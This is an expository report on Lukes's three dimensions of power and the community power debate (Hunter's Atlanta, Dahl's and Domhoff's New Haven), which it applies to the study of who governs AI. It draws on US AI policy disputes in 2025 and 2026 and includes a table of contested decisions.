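# Lukes's three dimensions of power and the community power debate, applied to AI

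## The community power debate and the three faces of power

The community power debate was a dispute among American and British social scientists, from the early 1950s into the 1970s, over how to find out who holds power in a town or city. It began with two books that described small elites as controlling American life, and political scientists who thought the evidence for this was poor soon joined in. The participants disagreed about method, specifically what power is and what an investigator would have to observe to find it. They also disagreed about whether a ruling elite dominated American politics or competing groups shared power. Lukes (2005) points out in *Power* that nobody could settle the second question without answering the first.

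### From Hunter to Lukes

Floyd Hunter, a sociologist who had spent years working for community agencies, published *Community Power Structure* in 1953. It studied Atlanta under the pseudonym "Regional City". Hunter identified a small circle of business leaders by asking well-placed residents whom they thought powerful. In his account, these men controlled what public and private agencies spent on health and welfare, and used luncheon clubs and fraternal associations to limit discussion of issues they had not approved. He also wrote that obedience to them had become habitual. Domhoff, a sociologist who openly sides with Hunter, writes in his overview *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that earlier studies of local power had no systematic method.

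C. Wright Mills did not dispute Hunter's book, which he called "workmanlike". In *The Power Elite* (1956), he studied the nation rather than one city and argued that the corporate rich, political insiders and military chiefs formed a single overlapping elite. He documented this elite through the social and economic ties among people in top posts. He also held that such people matter even when they do nothing, because their failure to decide can have larger consequences than their decisions.

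Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither Hunter nor Mills had tested his main claim against a series of specific decisions. Dahl argued that anyone who believed in a ruling elite should be able to show that it regularly got its way on important decisions when other groups wanted something different. He then traced decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban renewal, public education and party nominations, and reported the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). Different groups had won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Scholars who shared this conclusion became known as pluralists. They called Hunter and Mills elitists, a label that Domhoff thinks unfair, since both men wanted more democracy and disliked what they had found.

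Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz agreed with much of Dahl's criticism but thought his own method missed issues that never came up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used "nondecision-making" to mean confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They took the term "mobilisation of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who had argued that every organisation lets some conflicts in and shuts others out. Pluralists objected that nobody can observe an event that did not happen. In response, Bachrach and Baratz partly conceded the point in their 1970 book, accepting that an investigator must find a conflict, open or hidden, before speaking of nondecisions, and must presume consensus where nobody has a grievance.

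Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, made that concession his main target in the first edition of *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that silence should not be taken for agreement, since power might already have shaped what people believe and want, so that no grievance ever formed. He also objected that his predecessors still looked for choices by individuals, when an institution's bias can persist through routine and collective habit without anyone choosing it.

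An example from Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 paper shows the difference. A sentry points his gun at an unarmed man in uniform and orders him to halt, and the man halts. If he stops out of fear, the sentry has exercised power. If he stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has not exercised power by their definition, because the two men's values do not conflict. Lukes's argument raises the further question of how the soldier came to hold that belief and who benefits from his holding it.

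In 1974, Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting someone in a manner contrary to that person's interests. By 2005 he called this definition a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use, and because a powerful person can also advance the interests of others. He had been describing domination, which is only one kind of power. An investigator who shows that someone has power over a group therefore still needs evidence that the group has been harmed before concluding that it has.

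### The three faces and the evidence each one needs

Lukes describes three "dimensions" of power. This section calls all three "faces", the older term, which Bachrach and Baratz used for the first two. To illustrate them, suppose that a school's head teacher wants to keep a heavy homework load, and that a parents' council can vote on school policy.

The first face of power is prevailing over others in open conflict about a decision. For example, some parents propose to cut the homework, the head argues against them, and the council rejects the proposal by nine votes to four. The evidence is the minutes, which show what each side wanted beforehand and who got it. One vote proves little, since the head may have agreed with a majority that would have voted the same way without him. The evidence would be much stronger if he kept winning contested votes, including some where the majority initially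 disagreed with him.

The second face, also called agenda control, is keeping issues or options from reaching the point of decision. Suppose a mother writes twice to ask for a discussion of homework. The head, who draws up the agenda, rules that homework is a teaching matter and therefore outside the council's business. There is no vote, and anyone who reads only the minutes will conclude that the school has no dispute about homework. The investigator needs evidence of a suppressed issue, such as the two letters, the head's ruling, and testimony from other parents who saw what happened and did not bother to write. The ruling is a nondecision, meaning a choice, rule or practice that suppresses a challenge before it becomes an issue for decision. The rule behind it, which reserves teaching matters to the staff, is part of the school's mobilisation of bias, the rules, values and procedures that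 favour some issues and groups over others. That rule may predate the head, and whoever wrote it may not have meant to silence parents.

The third face is shaping what people believe and want so that they raise no objection. Now no parent writes at all. For years the school has told families in its newsletters that heavy homework is the mark of a good school, and the parents have come to want it. An investigator who searches for letters and rulings will find none. The investigator needs evidence of where the parents' belief came from and what they would have thought without the newsletters. What they would have thought is the counterfactual baseline, and it is hard to establish because contented people look the same from outside as people whose discontent never formed. Parents at a similar school with no such newsletters would offer an imperfect comparison. The head may also be right about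 homework, or the parents may have reached their view independently.

Lukes insists that claims about the third face can be tested empirically. His critics have doubted this, mainly because he appeals to people's "real interests". These are what would be good for people, or what they would want if they were free of another's power, rather than what they now say they want.

In practice the faces blend into one another. Lukes makes this point in a new preface to his book, written about four years after the 2021 third edition and published by Circus Bazaar magazine. He gives the example of censorship, where people first keep quiet because they fear punishment, then censor themselves without any threat, and may come to believe what they were once only afraid to contradict. Something similar could happen at the school, where parents who have lost several votes may stop writing letters and eventually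 stop minding. An investigator arriving then would find only the third face, although the parents' acquiescence came mostly from the first.

### Power over AI and power through AI

Hin-Yan Liu's *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early attempt to apply this scheme to AI. It distinguishes three levels of AI power, "roughly mapping onto" those of Lukes. On the first level, AI displaces everyday decisions about individuals or groups. The second concerns the direction in which a society develops, with its effects on rights and values, and the third concerns threats to the existence of humanity. The match is loose because Liu's levels rise with the size of what is at risk, whereas Lukes's dimensions differ in how power works. For example, an authority could impose a small fine or start a war in the same way, by winning an open contest over a decision. Liu comes nearer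 to the third face when he separately suggests that AI tends to make people feel inferior and to weaken their existing means of checking power, since someone who feels inferior to a system may not think of objecting to it.

Discussions of "AI and power" also tend to merge two questions that need different inquiries. The first is who has power over AI, meaning which companies, officials, investors or engineers decide what gets built and on what terms. Hunter and Dahl asked a similar question about cities, and their methods carry over fairly directly. The second is what power is exercised over people through AI systems, which requires studying the people affected, such as job applicants, patients or tenants. An organisation can have much of one kind of power and little of the other. A small employer that rents a hiring tool has almost no power over AI, since it cannot alter how the supplier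 trains the model, but the tool may still give it a great deal of power over the people who apply to it for work.

In the new preface, Lukes argues that an AI system cannot itself hold social or political power. Such power belongs to individual or collective agents, not to "machines or algorithms", because we hold the powerful responsible and expect their power to serve their interests. He declines to predict what AI means for power, because nobody can speak confidently about developments still under way. He says only that AI empowers people with the expertise to use it over people who lack that expertise.

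Lukes relies on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that AI models are not agents. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They argue that the models have no conception of truth and falsity, and do not revise their picture of the world or form new goals as humans do. Lukes adds that the models cannot tell what is moral from what is merely customary.

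His summary omits a qualification. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not acquire the abilities of an agent at some point, but they say that existing systems were very far from doing so. That judgement concerns the technology of early 2025 and needs checking again as systems change. Power also remains part of their argument. They observe that bureaucratic categories often embed oppressive assumptions, and they warn that centralised ownership of large models may let the owners take the gains at other people's expense. If a model is a technology in the same sense as a bureaucracy, the proper object of study is the people who own and run it.

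In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) agrees that a system that only applies pre-programmed rules may be just a tool, in which case the people who installed it hold the power. But some systems act on what they have learned, at a speed and scale that their operators cannot effectively control. By his rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users, and that they need neither consciousness nor moral agency to do so.

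Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an agent and how much control operators really have. An investigator can begin work without resolving it. From here on, this report names the person or organisation behind a system wherever an investigator can find one, and uses "the system's power" only for the system's measured effect on what people do. This convention preserves Lukes's concern with responsibility. It also allows for the cases that worry Lazar, in which the effect is plain and nobody appears to control it. In those cases, investigators should report the absence of a controller and not use the phrase "the system's power" to hide it.

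Consider a hypothetical county housing office that has bought an AI assistant from an outside supplier. The assistant recommends to caseworkers whether to accept each claim for housing support, condenses tenants' complaints into a weekly page for managers, and advises tenants who write in through the office's website. If a claimant contests a refusal and loses because the caseworker follows the recommendation, that is a possible case of the first face of power. If the assistant keeps listing complaints about damp under "general maintenance", so that managers never discuss damp, that would point to the second. If tenants who had consulted the assistant came to regard a year's wait for repairs as normal and stopped complaining, that might indicate the third. The county that bought the assistant, the managers who wrote its instructions, and the supplier that trained it might each have produced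 these effects on purpose, by accident, or not at all.

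## How to find out who governs a city

Researchers in the community power debate used three methods to find out who governs a city. The reputational method was to ask informants who was powerful, the positional method was to count who held the top posts, and the decisional method was to trace who won actual decisions. For some years, scholars who used the same method tended to reach the same answer. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, observed that sociologists regularly found power concentrated in a few hands and political scientists regularly found it widely spread. There were exceptions on both sides. Anton (1963), in *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics*, attributed the difference to what each school assumed about its subject. An investigator therefore needs to know how each method works and what it is likely to miss.

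### The reputational method: Hunter in Atlanta

Hunter ran a boys' club in Atlanta until 1948, when his employers dismissed him for letting the former US vice president Henry Wallace use a room for a speech against segregation. He later returned as a doctoral student to find out where the city's new policies came from. Domhoff, in *Atlanta*, describes the procedure, which had five steps:

1. Hunter collected lists of leaders in business, government, civic life and "society" from the Chamber of Commerce, the League of Women Voters, the Community Council, newspaper reporters and others. The lists contained 175 names.
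2. He asked 14 judges, mostly upper-middle-class professionals who knew the city well, to pick the top ten leaders from the lists.
3. He kept the 40 people with the most votes. According to Sociopedia's *Hunter, Floyd*, these were ten from each of the four sectors.
4. He interviewed 27 of the 40. He asked them who the most important leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and what the two main issues before the city were.
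5. He put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the Black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers.

Most of these people thought that a few men, mostly from big business, ran Atlanta, but which man they ranked first depended on how the question was worded. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader, yet 21 of the 27 would have put the chairman of Georgia Power & Light in charge of a new policy committee, because the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs. When asked about the main issues, 23 of 26 named a business association's plan for growth, while Black leaders named better schools and housing.

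Interviews of this kind can reveal how a policy develops before it becomes public. Hunter learned that a proposal usually began among friends at lunch or in a club. The friends tried it out on other business cliques, then took it to a private discussion group, and perhaps planted a story in a newspaper. They often dropped ideas that seemed likely to meet resistance. A researcher who started from the first public announcement would have missed all of this.

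A reputation for power may be based on little more than gossip. Hunter's critics suspected that a man could earn one through newspaper publicity or a single success, and that the choice of judges could bias the result. Even top influentials often have only partial knowledge, according to advice for interviewers in the Grazian-Archive, and an interviewer who reveals his own impressions will influence later answers.

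Domhoff replies that Hunter's list did not constrain his interviewees, because Hunter added five people who were not on it after they each received four or more nominations. This shows that interviewees could depart from the list, but it may still have influenced them. The procedure also determined the number of leaders. A researcher who keeps 40 names will report 40 leaders in any city, and one who takes ten from each sector cannot use the list to show which sector dominates. Hunter's evidence that business dominated came from the interviews, and the method had already identified his 27 main interviewees as powerful. He claimed only that they were a representative sample of the city's leaders.

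### The positional method: Mills and shared directorships

Mills looked for his national elite in the command posts of large corporations, the government and the armed forces. To do the same in a city, a researcher lists its largest organisations, finds the names of their directors and senior officers in public sources, and records each person's education, career, clubs and other posts. If a group's share of the top posts is far larger than its share of the population, Domhoff treats this as a sign that the group is powerful.

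A researcher can use the same records to map shared directorships. Two organisations are linked when one person sits on both boards, so a person with *k* seats creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links. Three seats create three links, and seven seats create 21. A few directors with many seats can therefore account for many of the links in what looks like a dense network.

Other researchers can check the result of this method, and nobody powerful has to agree to an interview. Its main weakness is that people may not use the power their posts give them. New Haven had a Citizens Action Commission that was supposed to guide urban renewal, the federal programme under which cities bought and cleared "slum" land and resold it. Domhoff reports in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* that ten of the commission's 18 original members belonged to the Chamber of Commerce. A count of posts would suggest that business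 was central to the programme. But Dahl found that the commission simply approved what the mayor wanted, and Domhoff agrees that it existed mainly for public relations.

Pluralists also objected that people's origins and careers do not show how they will decide. Mills himself regarded positional evidence as only part of the problem.

### The decisional method: Dahl in New Haven

Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, complained that believers in a hidden elite could hold on to their theory whatever the evidence. If a town's visible leaders turned out not to rule it, a believer could point to secret leaders behind them, and then to others behind those. Set out in full, Dahl's own test for a ruling elite has three conditions:

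1. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group.
2. There must be a fair sample of important political decisions on which this group wanted something different from any other likely group.
3. In those cases, the group must regularly get its way.

The second condition excludes much evidence. If a town's bankers and shopkeepers both want a car park, building it doesn't show which group is stronger. Researchers also can't apply the test to an elite so secure that nobody openly opposes it, which is why later critics wanted evidence of nondecisions as well.

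Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, gave the pluralists rules for research in *How to Study Community Power* (1960). Researchers should begin by asking whether anyone runs the town, rather than assuming that someone does. They should choose in advance several issues that people generally agree are important, then use documents, newspapers and witnesses to establish what the participants actually did. Polsby also warned against treating a coalition as permanent, because it might last no longer than the issue that produced it.

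Dahl's study of New Haven, a city of about 160,000 people, is the best-known application of this approach. He and his assistants interviewed participants and reconstructed the decisions on urban renewal, public education and party nominations. They recorded who initiated proposals that were adopted, who vetoed other people's proposals, and whose proposals failed, then counted each person's successes and defeats. Dahl also listed 231 "social notables" (families that had attended a debutante ball) and 238 "economic notables" (such as bank directors and large property owners) to see how often they appeared among the winners.

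Dahl found that economic notables rarely controlled New Haven's decisions on education, party nominations or urban renewal. In education, he examined eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959, on matters such as eye tests and teacher promotions. Nearly all the successful participants held an official position in the school system, and none was an economic notable. Party leaders settled the nominations. In urban renewal, notables appeared 27 times as often as chance would predict, but they still made up only a tenth of the participants, and Dahl gave most of the credit to the mayor, Richard Lee. He concluded that New Haven had "dispersed inequalities", meaning that some people had money, others had votes or public office, and no group had everything.

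The great merit of a study like this is that it can prove a claim about power wrong. If a man reputed to be powerful keeps losing, the study will show it. But the result depends on who chose the issues. Domhoff points out that most notables lived in the suburbs or sent their children to private schools, so they had little reason to fight over school matters such as eye tests. Dahl himself noticed their lack of interest. Business leaders did care about the cost of the schools, over which the Board of Finance had strong influence. Its members came overwhelmingly from business, and it prepared spending estimates that the elected aldermen could cut but not increase. Both parties also required their leaders to live in the city, which kept most notables out of party office whether or not they had influence over it.

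Counting successes also raises problems. *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, argues that Dahl never explained what he meant by a veto. It also cites Sidney Silverman, a British member of parliament whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to save it. Counting successes by who initiated them would credit this one to Silverman, although he could not have achieved it alone.

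### Domhoff's restudy of New Haven

Domhoff returned to New Haven in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. He interviewed planners and business leaders and read the records of the Chamber of Commerce, the City Plan Commission and the Redevelopment Agency. Dahl gave him the transcripts of the original interviews. In the 1990s he also used the papers of Lee and of Edward Logue, who had run redevelopment for Lee.

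Domhoff began with a positional analysis. In a supplement to *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, he started from the 25 directors of the First New Haven National Bank and traced their links to other boards. The resulting network included 54 of the 69 New Haven firms listed in a national business directory for 1959, as well as five corporate law firms. His main article puts the number of listed firms at 60, which would raise the share in the network from 78 to 90 per cent. The network also included 416 people, 97 of whom lived outside the area. The bank was the most central organisation, with 52 connections to 28 others.

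Domhoff denies that the bank came first merely because he had started there. He is probably right, because the starting point affects which firms a search reaches but not how many directors each firm shares with others. However, the network was less tightly knit than its size might suggest, since only 96 of the 416 people in it sat on two or more boards. By the formula given earlier, those 96 created 286 links, more than half of which came from 15 people.

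Domhoff presents a central position as support for other evidence, since it does not prove power on its own. One of Dahl's own informants, a lawyer at the Redevelopment Agency, said the bank was "at the top of the power structure". The assistant who wrote up the interview commented that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

Domhoff also disputed Dahl's finding that business leaders and high society were largely separate. Only 24 people had appeared on both Dahl's list of economic notables and his list of high society, which he based on debutante balls. Domhoff used membership of three social clubs instead and found that 43 per cent of the economic notables belonged to at least one. Some of the extra overlap comes from using a broader measure, because the clubs covered about 1,350 families and Dahl's social list only 231. But Dahl's social list was also poorly suited to the comparison,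 because almost a third of the guests at two of the balls were Yale professors or administrators, who were unlikely to appear on a list of business leaders.

The larger dispute concerned urban renewal. In Dahl's account, the programme was stalled until Lee took office in 1954 and coaxed reluctant businessmen into supporting it. Domhoff found that business leaders had promoted such plans since the early 1940s. In 1941 the City Plan Commission, chaired by a telephone executive, hired a planner whose 1943 report proposed institutional use for Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood near Yale. City officials discussed the area with senior people at Yale in October 1951, two years before Lee's election. Yale's interest mattered because federal rules required a private buyer for the cleared land. Domhoff attributes the delay before 1954 mainly to federal law, a pending court case and a dispute over who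 would pay for a new road.

The Chamber's minutes are his most striking evidence. In November 1953, about two weeks after Lee's victory, five Chamber officers gave Lee lunch and explained "the entire program" to him. Lee told them he agreed entirely. Nobody wrote these minutes to persuade later scholars, so they are good evidence against Dahl's picture of hesitant businessmen. Dahl had relied chiefly on interviews with Lee and Logue in 1957 and 1958, several years after the events, when Lee still hoped for higher office.

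Domhoff also disagrees with Dahl about why New Haven obtained so much federal money. By 1972 the city had received $1,018 per resident, against $453 in Newark, its nearest rival. Dahl credited the skill of the mayor's team, while Domhoff credits Prescott Bush, a US senator who was a Yale trustee and sat on the committee that oversaw the programme. Even without New Haven, Connecticut ranked second among the states in money per person. That would fit the influence of a senator who worked for the whole state, but one talented mayor could hardly explain it.

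Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale "ruled" New Haven while Lee and Logue "governed" it. The documents do not fully establish this, and he accepts that the minutes do not prove that the Chamber caused the programme. Lee agreed with the Chamber, so under Dahl's second condition the episode cannot show which of them would have won if they had disagreed. The rebuilding of Church Street, the main shopping street, comes closer to a test. Lee and Logue took a modest plan to the bank, whose directors said they would support only a bigger one, and the bigger one went ahead. But Yale lost the Oak Street housing site to developers who complained to federal administrators that the bidding was rigged.

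Domhoff concludes from this that researchers can rarely use the decisional method well until enough time has passed for internal records to become available. That would seriously handicap anyone studying a recent decision, including one about AI policy.

### The pluralist reply and later reassessments

According to Domhoff, Dahl replied in a 1979 review that Domhoff's definition of the upper class left out Jews and Italians. Domhoff answered that the clubs had excluded them and he had only recorded the fact. Polsby defended the New Haven study in a new edition of his book in 1980. In 2003, Douglas Rae, a later Yale scholar, deplored what urban renewal had done to the city's poor but still thought Dahl had correctly described how it happened.

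The pluralists also had a more general answer. *Community Power Studies*, an encyclopaedia overview, explains that they expected people to have influence on the few matters that concerned them most and little elsewhere. They also thought that elections would force the wealthy to seek popular support. On this view, business would be expected to have strong influence over downtown land, and a critic would have to show that this influence extended to other issues. Domhoff's material on the Board of Finance is a start, but most of his new evidence concerns redevelopment.

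*Power in New Haven* also pointed out that Dahl had almost ignored the city's Black residents. Many of the important disputes of the early 1960s were about their treatment, including the integration of schools and housing, and severe riots followed later in the decade. These conflicts count against Dahl's claim that politicians were alert to what citizens wanted, because a whole section of the city evidently felt left out, though they do not show that a single elite ruled New Haven.

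*Community Power Studies* makes a similar observation about the whole debate. Pluralists could show that no small elite controlled everything, while their critics could show that poorer people had little say, and the two findings are compatible. Partly for this reason, interest in the dispute declined after the 1970s. The political scientist Clarence Stone and others turned to "urban regimes", the informal arrangements through which public bodies and private interests govern together. They asked how these arrangements form and which concerns they favour. This approach suits a case like New Haven, where the mayor needed the bank's support and the bank needed someone who could deal with voters and federal officials.

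### Several methods in one city

When different methods identify the same people, the result is harder to dismiss as a product of any one method. Atlanta offers the best test of this. In a study published in 1964, M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist sympathetic to pluralism, repeated Hunter's reputational study there and also examined particular issues. Domhoff reports that the people Jennings identified included 23 of the top 27 from Hunter's study. Most of those with a reputation for influence had influenced at least one issue, and those with the strongest reputations appeared to have the most influence. Jennings concluded that the reputational method was fallible but less misleading than its critics claimed.

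The agreement was incomplete because the method missed the people Jennings called "economic dominants", such as local manufacturers and the branch managers of national companies. Domhoff answers that downtown landowners, rather than manufacturers, are the dominant economic group in a city. He may be right, but the disagreement also shows how much a positional study depends on which posts the researcher counts. In Atlanta, reputations matched decisions better than they matched economic position as Jennings defined it.

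Stone's 1976 study gave the detailed account of government decisions that Hunter had lacked. He followed Atlanta's urban renewal programme from 1950 to 1970 and found that downtown business interests achieved nearly all their main aims between 1954 and 1962. They later got land for a stadium and a civic centre, while neighbourhoods that repeatedly asked for public housing did not get it. Black residents protested, and in November 1966 the mayor announced a goal of 17,000 homes for people on low and moderate incomes. A researcher who had ended the study then would have recorded a major victory for the protesters, but the city built only a few thousand of the homes.

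Domhoff reports that a 1963 study of Dallas by Carol Thometz used all three methods and reached the same conclusion with each. He gives no details, so it is hard to judge how independent the three results were. If a researcher uses a list of reputed leaders to choose whom to interview about decisions, for example, agreement between the two methods is less impressive. Pluralists objected that Southern cities, especially Atlanta and Dallas, were unusual, and they continued to cite New Haven. Hunter and two colleagues had already reported similar findings from Salem, Massachusetts, in 1956. Those findings met the objection about the South, but the objection about reputations remained because the study had used the reputational method again.

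## How to find out who governs AI

Researchers can use the positional, reputational and decisional methods to study AI policy, but no single body governs AI. In the United States, Congress, the White House, federal agencies and fifty state governments all make rules about it, and companies decide much of what they build. Researchers should therefore say at the start which decisions they are studying. American policy between July 2025 and December 2026 is a useful test case because companies, officials and campaigners openly disagreed several times in that period and left records of what they wanted.

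### Who holds the posts

A positional study starts with a list of official posts and the people in them. For AI, the list would include the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the US president. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members and two co-chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

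The researcher then records each person's career and financial interests, and the rules for recording them affect the result. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted 12 technology executives and one university researcher. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* found that every member stood to gain from AI. It listed the physicist John Martinis as a co-founder of the quantum-computing company Qolab, but a count by main occupation might class him as an academic.

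On either count, technology companies hold most of the seats. But PCAST only gives advice. New Haven's Citizens Action Commission was also full of business leaders, while the mayor made the decisions. To find out whether PCAST has influence, a researcher would have to compare its recommendations with later policy and check whether officials had already made up their minds.

A count of seats also misses people such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whom Trump left off his tech advisory council (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). Altman runs OpenAI. Musk owns the AI company xAI and spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

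Network diagrams can also make people look more closely connected than they are. If every pair of members counts as a link, as with shared directorships, the 15 people on PCAST produce 105 links from a single announcement. Investments may be better evidence of a shared interest. For example, R&D World reports that Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral.

Even a strong link doesn't show who influences whom. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang lobbied for months before the administration agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. It then reports that when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Trump lobbied the company's board directly, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days after he had left.

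Researchers also trace people who move between government and industry, a pattern critics call the revolving door. For example, the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, keeps a tracker called *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). A researcher couldn't judge from such a tracker whether moves into AI are unusually common without also knowing how many senior officials left the government and how many joined other industries. The Revolving Door Project also notes that Kratsios was once chief of staff at Thiel Capital, an investment firm.

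*Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) describes two camps that disagree about such moves. One thinks former regulators help companies obey the rules, and the other thinks officials come to favour the industry they oversee. The paper argues that what a move means depends on its context.

In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio go beyond counting by examining what happened after firms appointed former regulators. They mapped the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms and found that firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left the agency within the previous two years. They think this reflects the regulator's knowledge, but they also found that the simpler contracts signed after such appointments were more likely to need renegotiation, which raised their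 cost. The study is not about AI, but a researcher could make the same before-and-after comparison for government purchases of AI.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study of industry influence, lists 27 mechanisms by which companies might bend regulation to their own benefit and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. The revolving door appeared in 24 per cent of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection, but in only 5 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. For lobbying, the figures were 40 and 3 per cent. This suggests that investigators who start from a collection of striking cases, as many do, can greatly overestimate how often the press reports these mechanisms.

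The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They resolved their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as "hyping technologies", can be present even if the company did not get what it wanted, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

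Industry jobs can matter in research too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence, and reports that five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about these ties. To show that the ties affected the argument, a researcher would need to compare the article's recommendations with what the companies wanted.

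### Whom insiders name

To repeat Hunter's reputational study for AI, a researcher could collect names from trade associations, safety organisations, unions, congressional offices and state legislatures, then ask judges from each group to choose among them. The answers would depend heavily on the wording of the question, as they did in Atlanta. Judges will probably name the heads of famous companies if asked "Who is most influential in AI?", but they might name committee chairs and governors if asked "Whose opposition could stop Congress from overriding state AI laws?" The researcher should let judges add names, ask them for an example of what each person did, and report each group's answers separately.

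*Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) used a related approach, sending decision makers questionnaires about their own power and publishing anonymous portraits of them. "Alex", who works on policy at an AI research institute, claimed minimal influence inside it. But Alex draws up policy options with specialists and policymakers, which could be quite influential. People may not know how much their work affects others, or may prefer to sound modest, so Hunter's practice of asking people about others is a useful check.

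Published lists of "influential people" are weaker evidence than either kind of survey. A researcher might, for example, gather names from the interactive AI Influence Map introduced in Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026). But the editors of such lists decide how many people to include and in what categories. Unless they publish who the judges were and how much they agreed, readers can't tell a widely shared opinion from an editor's choice.

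Publicity makes this worse, because judges who follow the news will know the names of many executives and few campaigners or officials. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which journalists quoted corporate figures most often and nobody from civil society reached the top 25. They also cite a study of the *New York Times* in which 67 per cent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Two lists may agree simply because their editors read the same coverage.

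### Who won contested decisions

Dahl's method requires decisions where the supposed elite wanted something that others did not. The campaign to stop American states from regulating AI meets this requirement well. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), and technology companies have pressed for one national standard instead of different rules in each state.

Senator Ted Cruz suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. In June, the Senate Commerce Committee's text set the pause at ten years and tied it to $500 million in broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Sacks and Kratsios, who would later chair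 PCAST, also supported it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* listed 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

One of the opponents, Senator Marsha Blackburn, agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during the Senate's all-night session. Blackburn then joined Senator Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records the result.

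The vote alone gives a very misleading picture of this conflict. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, voted to remove it once he had lost. The only senator to vote against removing it was Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider budget bill. The roll call therefore puts Cruz on the winning side and suggests near-unanimity, although a compromise had seemed possible only days earlier.

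For this reason, the table below scores each decision against what the two sides first asked for. The entries on state laws, the executive order and the House bill draw on two Broadband Breakfast profiles of campaigners, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). EPIC is a privacy and civil liberties group, and CCIA is a trade association of technology companies. The entry on chips draws on Lau and colleagues.

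| Decision | Proposers or challengers, and what they first wanted | The other side, and what it wanted | Result by early December 2026 | Whose first position prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Cruz, Microsoft, Meta, Sacks and Kratsios: a ten-year pause | Cantwell and many state officials: no pause | The Senate removed it | Opponents |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | The Trump administration: lawsuits against state AI laws, and less broadband money for states with "onerous" ones | EPIC: no presidential override of state laws | Trump signed the order, but the legal question remained open | The administration on the order; undecided on state laws |
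| Sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Nvidia: permission to sell | Members of Congress from both parties: tighter controls | The administration gave permission; Nvidia later halted shipments, and lawmakers drafted stricter controls | Nvidia at first; now in doubt |
| Colorado's AI Act, May 2026 | xAI and the Justice Department: lawsuits against the 2024 Act | EPIC: strong safety and testing requirements | Colorado replaced the Act with a law based on notices before any court ruled | The challengers, in part |
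| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | State legislators: a broad AI law | CCIA: a veto | The governor signed it | Proposers |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan: national rules for large developers, with a bar on new state duties in three areas | EPIC: a federal law that builds on the strongest state protections | Trahan was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive | Undecided |

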